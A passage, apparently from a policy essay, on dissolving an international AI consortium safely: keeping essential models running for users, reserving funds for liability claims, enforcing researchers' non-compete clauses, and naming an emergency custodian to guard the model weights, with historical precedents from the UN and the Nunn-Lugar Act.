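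Hospitals and power companies might still depend on the consortium's models when it closed. The UN faced a milder version of this problem when it took over the League of Nations' work on epidemics. The General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) asked another UN body to continue that work until it was decided who should do it permanently. A successor to the consortium could likewise run essential models for, say, two years, without training stronger ones, while users moved to other suppliers.

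Victims of a faulty model may have nobody to sue once the consortium is dissolved. In 1956 a New York court ruled that the UN had not taken on the debts of a post-war relief agency by managing its closure, as Schmalenbach describes. The Coal and Steel Community could calculate its reserve because its loans had known amounts and due dates. Claims over AI have neither, so members should hold back part of the surplus for at least ten years and agree to cover any shortfall.

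The researchers' non-compete clauses might become unenforceable when their employer ceased to exist, unless the treaty gave the successor the right to enforce them. Paying researchers to do safer work would be affordable. If 2,000 of them knew dangerous methods, paying each $1 million a year for ten years would cost $20 billion, or 2% of Forethought's $1 trillion estimate for the largest training run.

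All these arrangements need a successor, and a consortium that collapsed in a war or a financial crisis might not have one. The founding treaty should therefore name an emergency custodian for the weights, with its own guards and a few years' funding set aside in advance. Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act to help secure Soviet nuclear weapons just before the Soviet Union ended. The warheads stayed where they were while governments argued, but someone could copy a model's weights in an afternoon.
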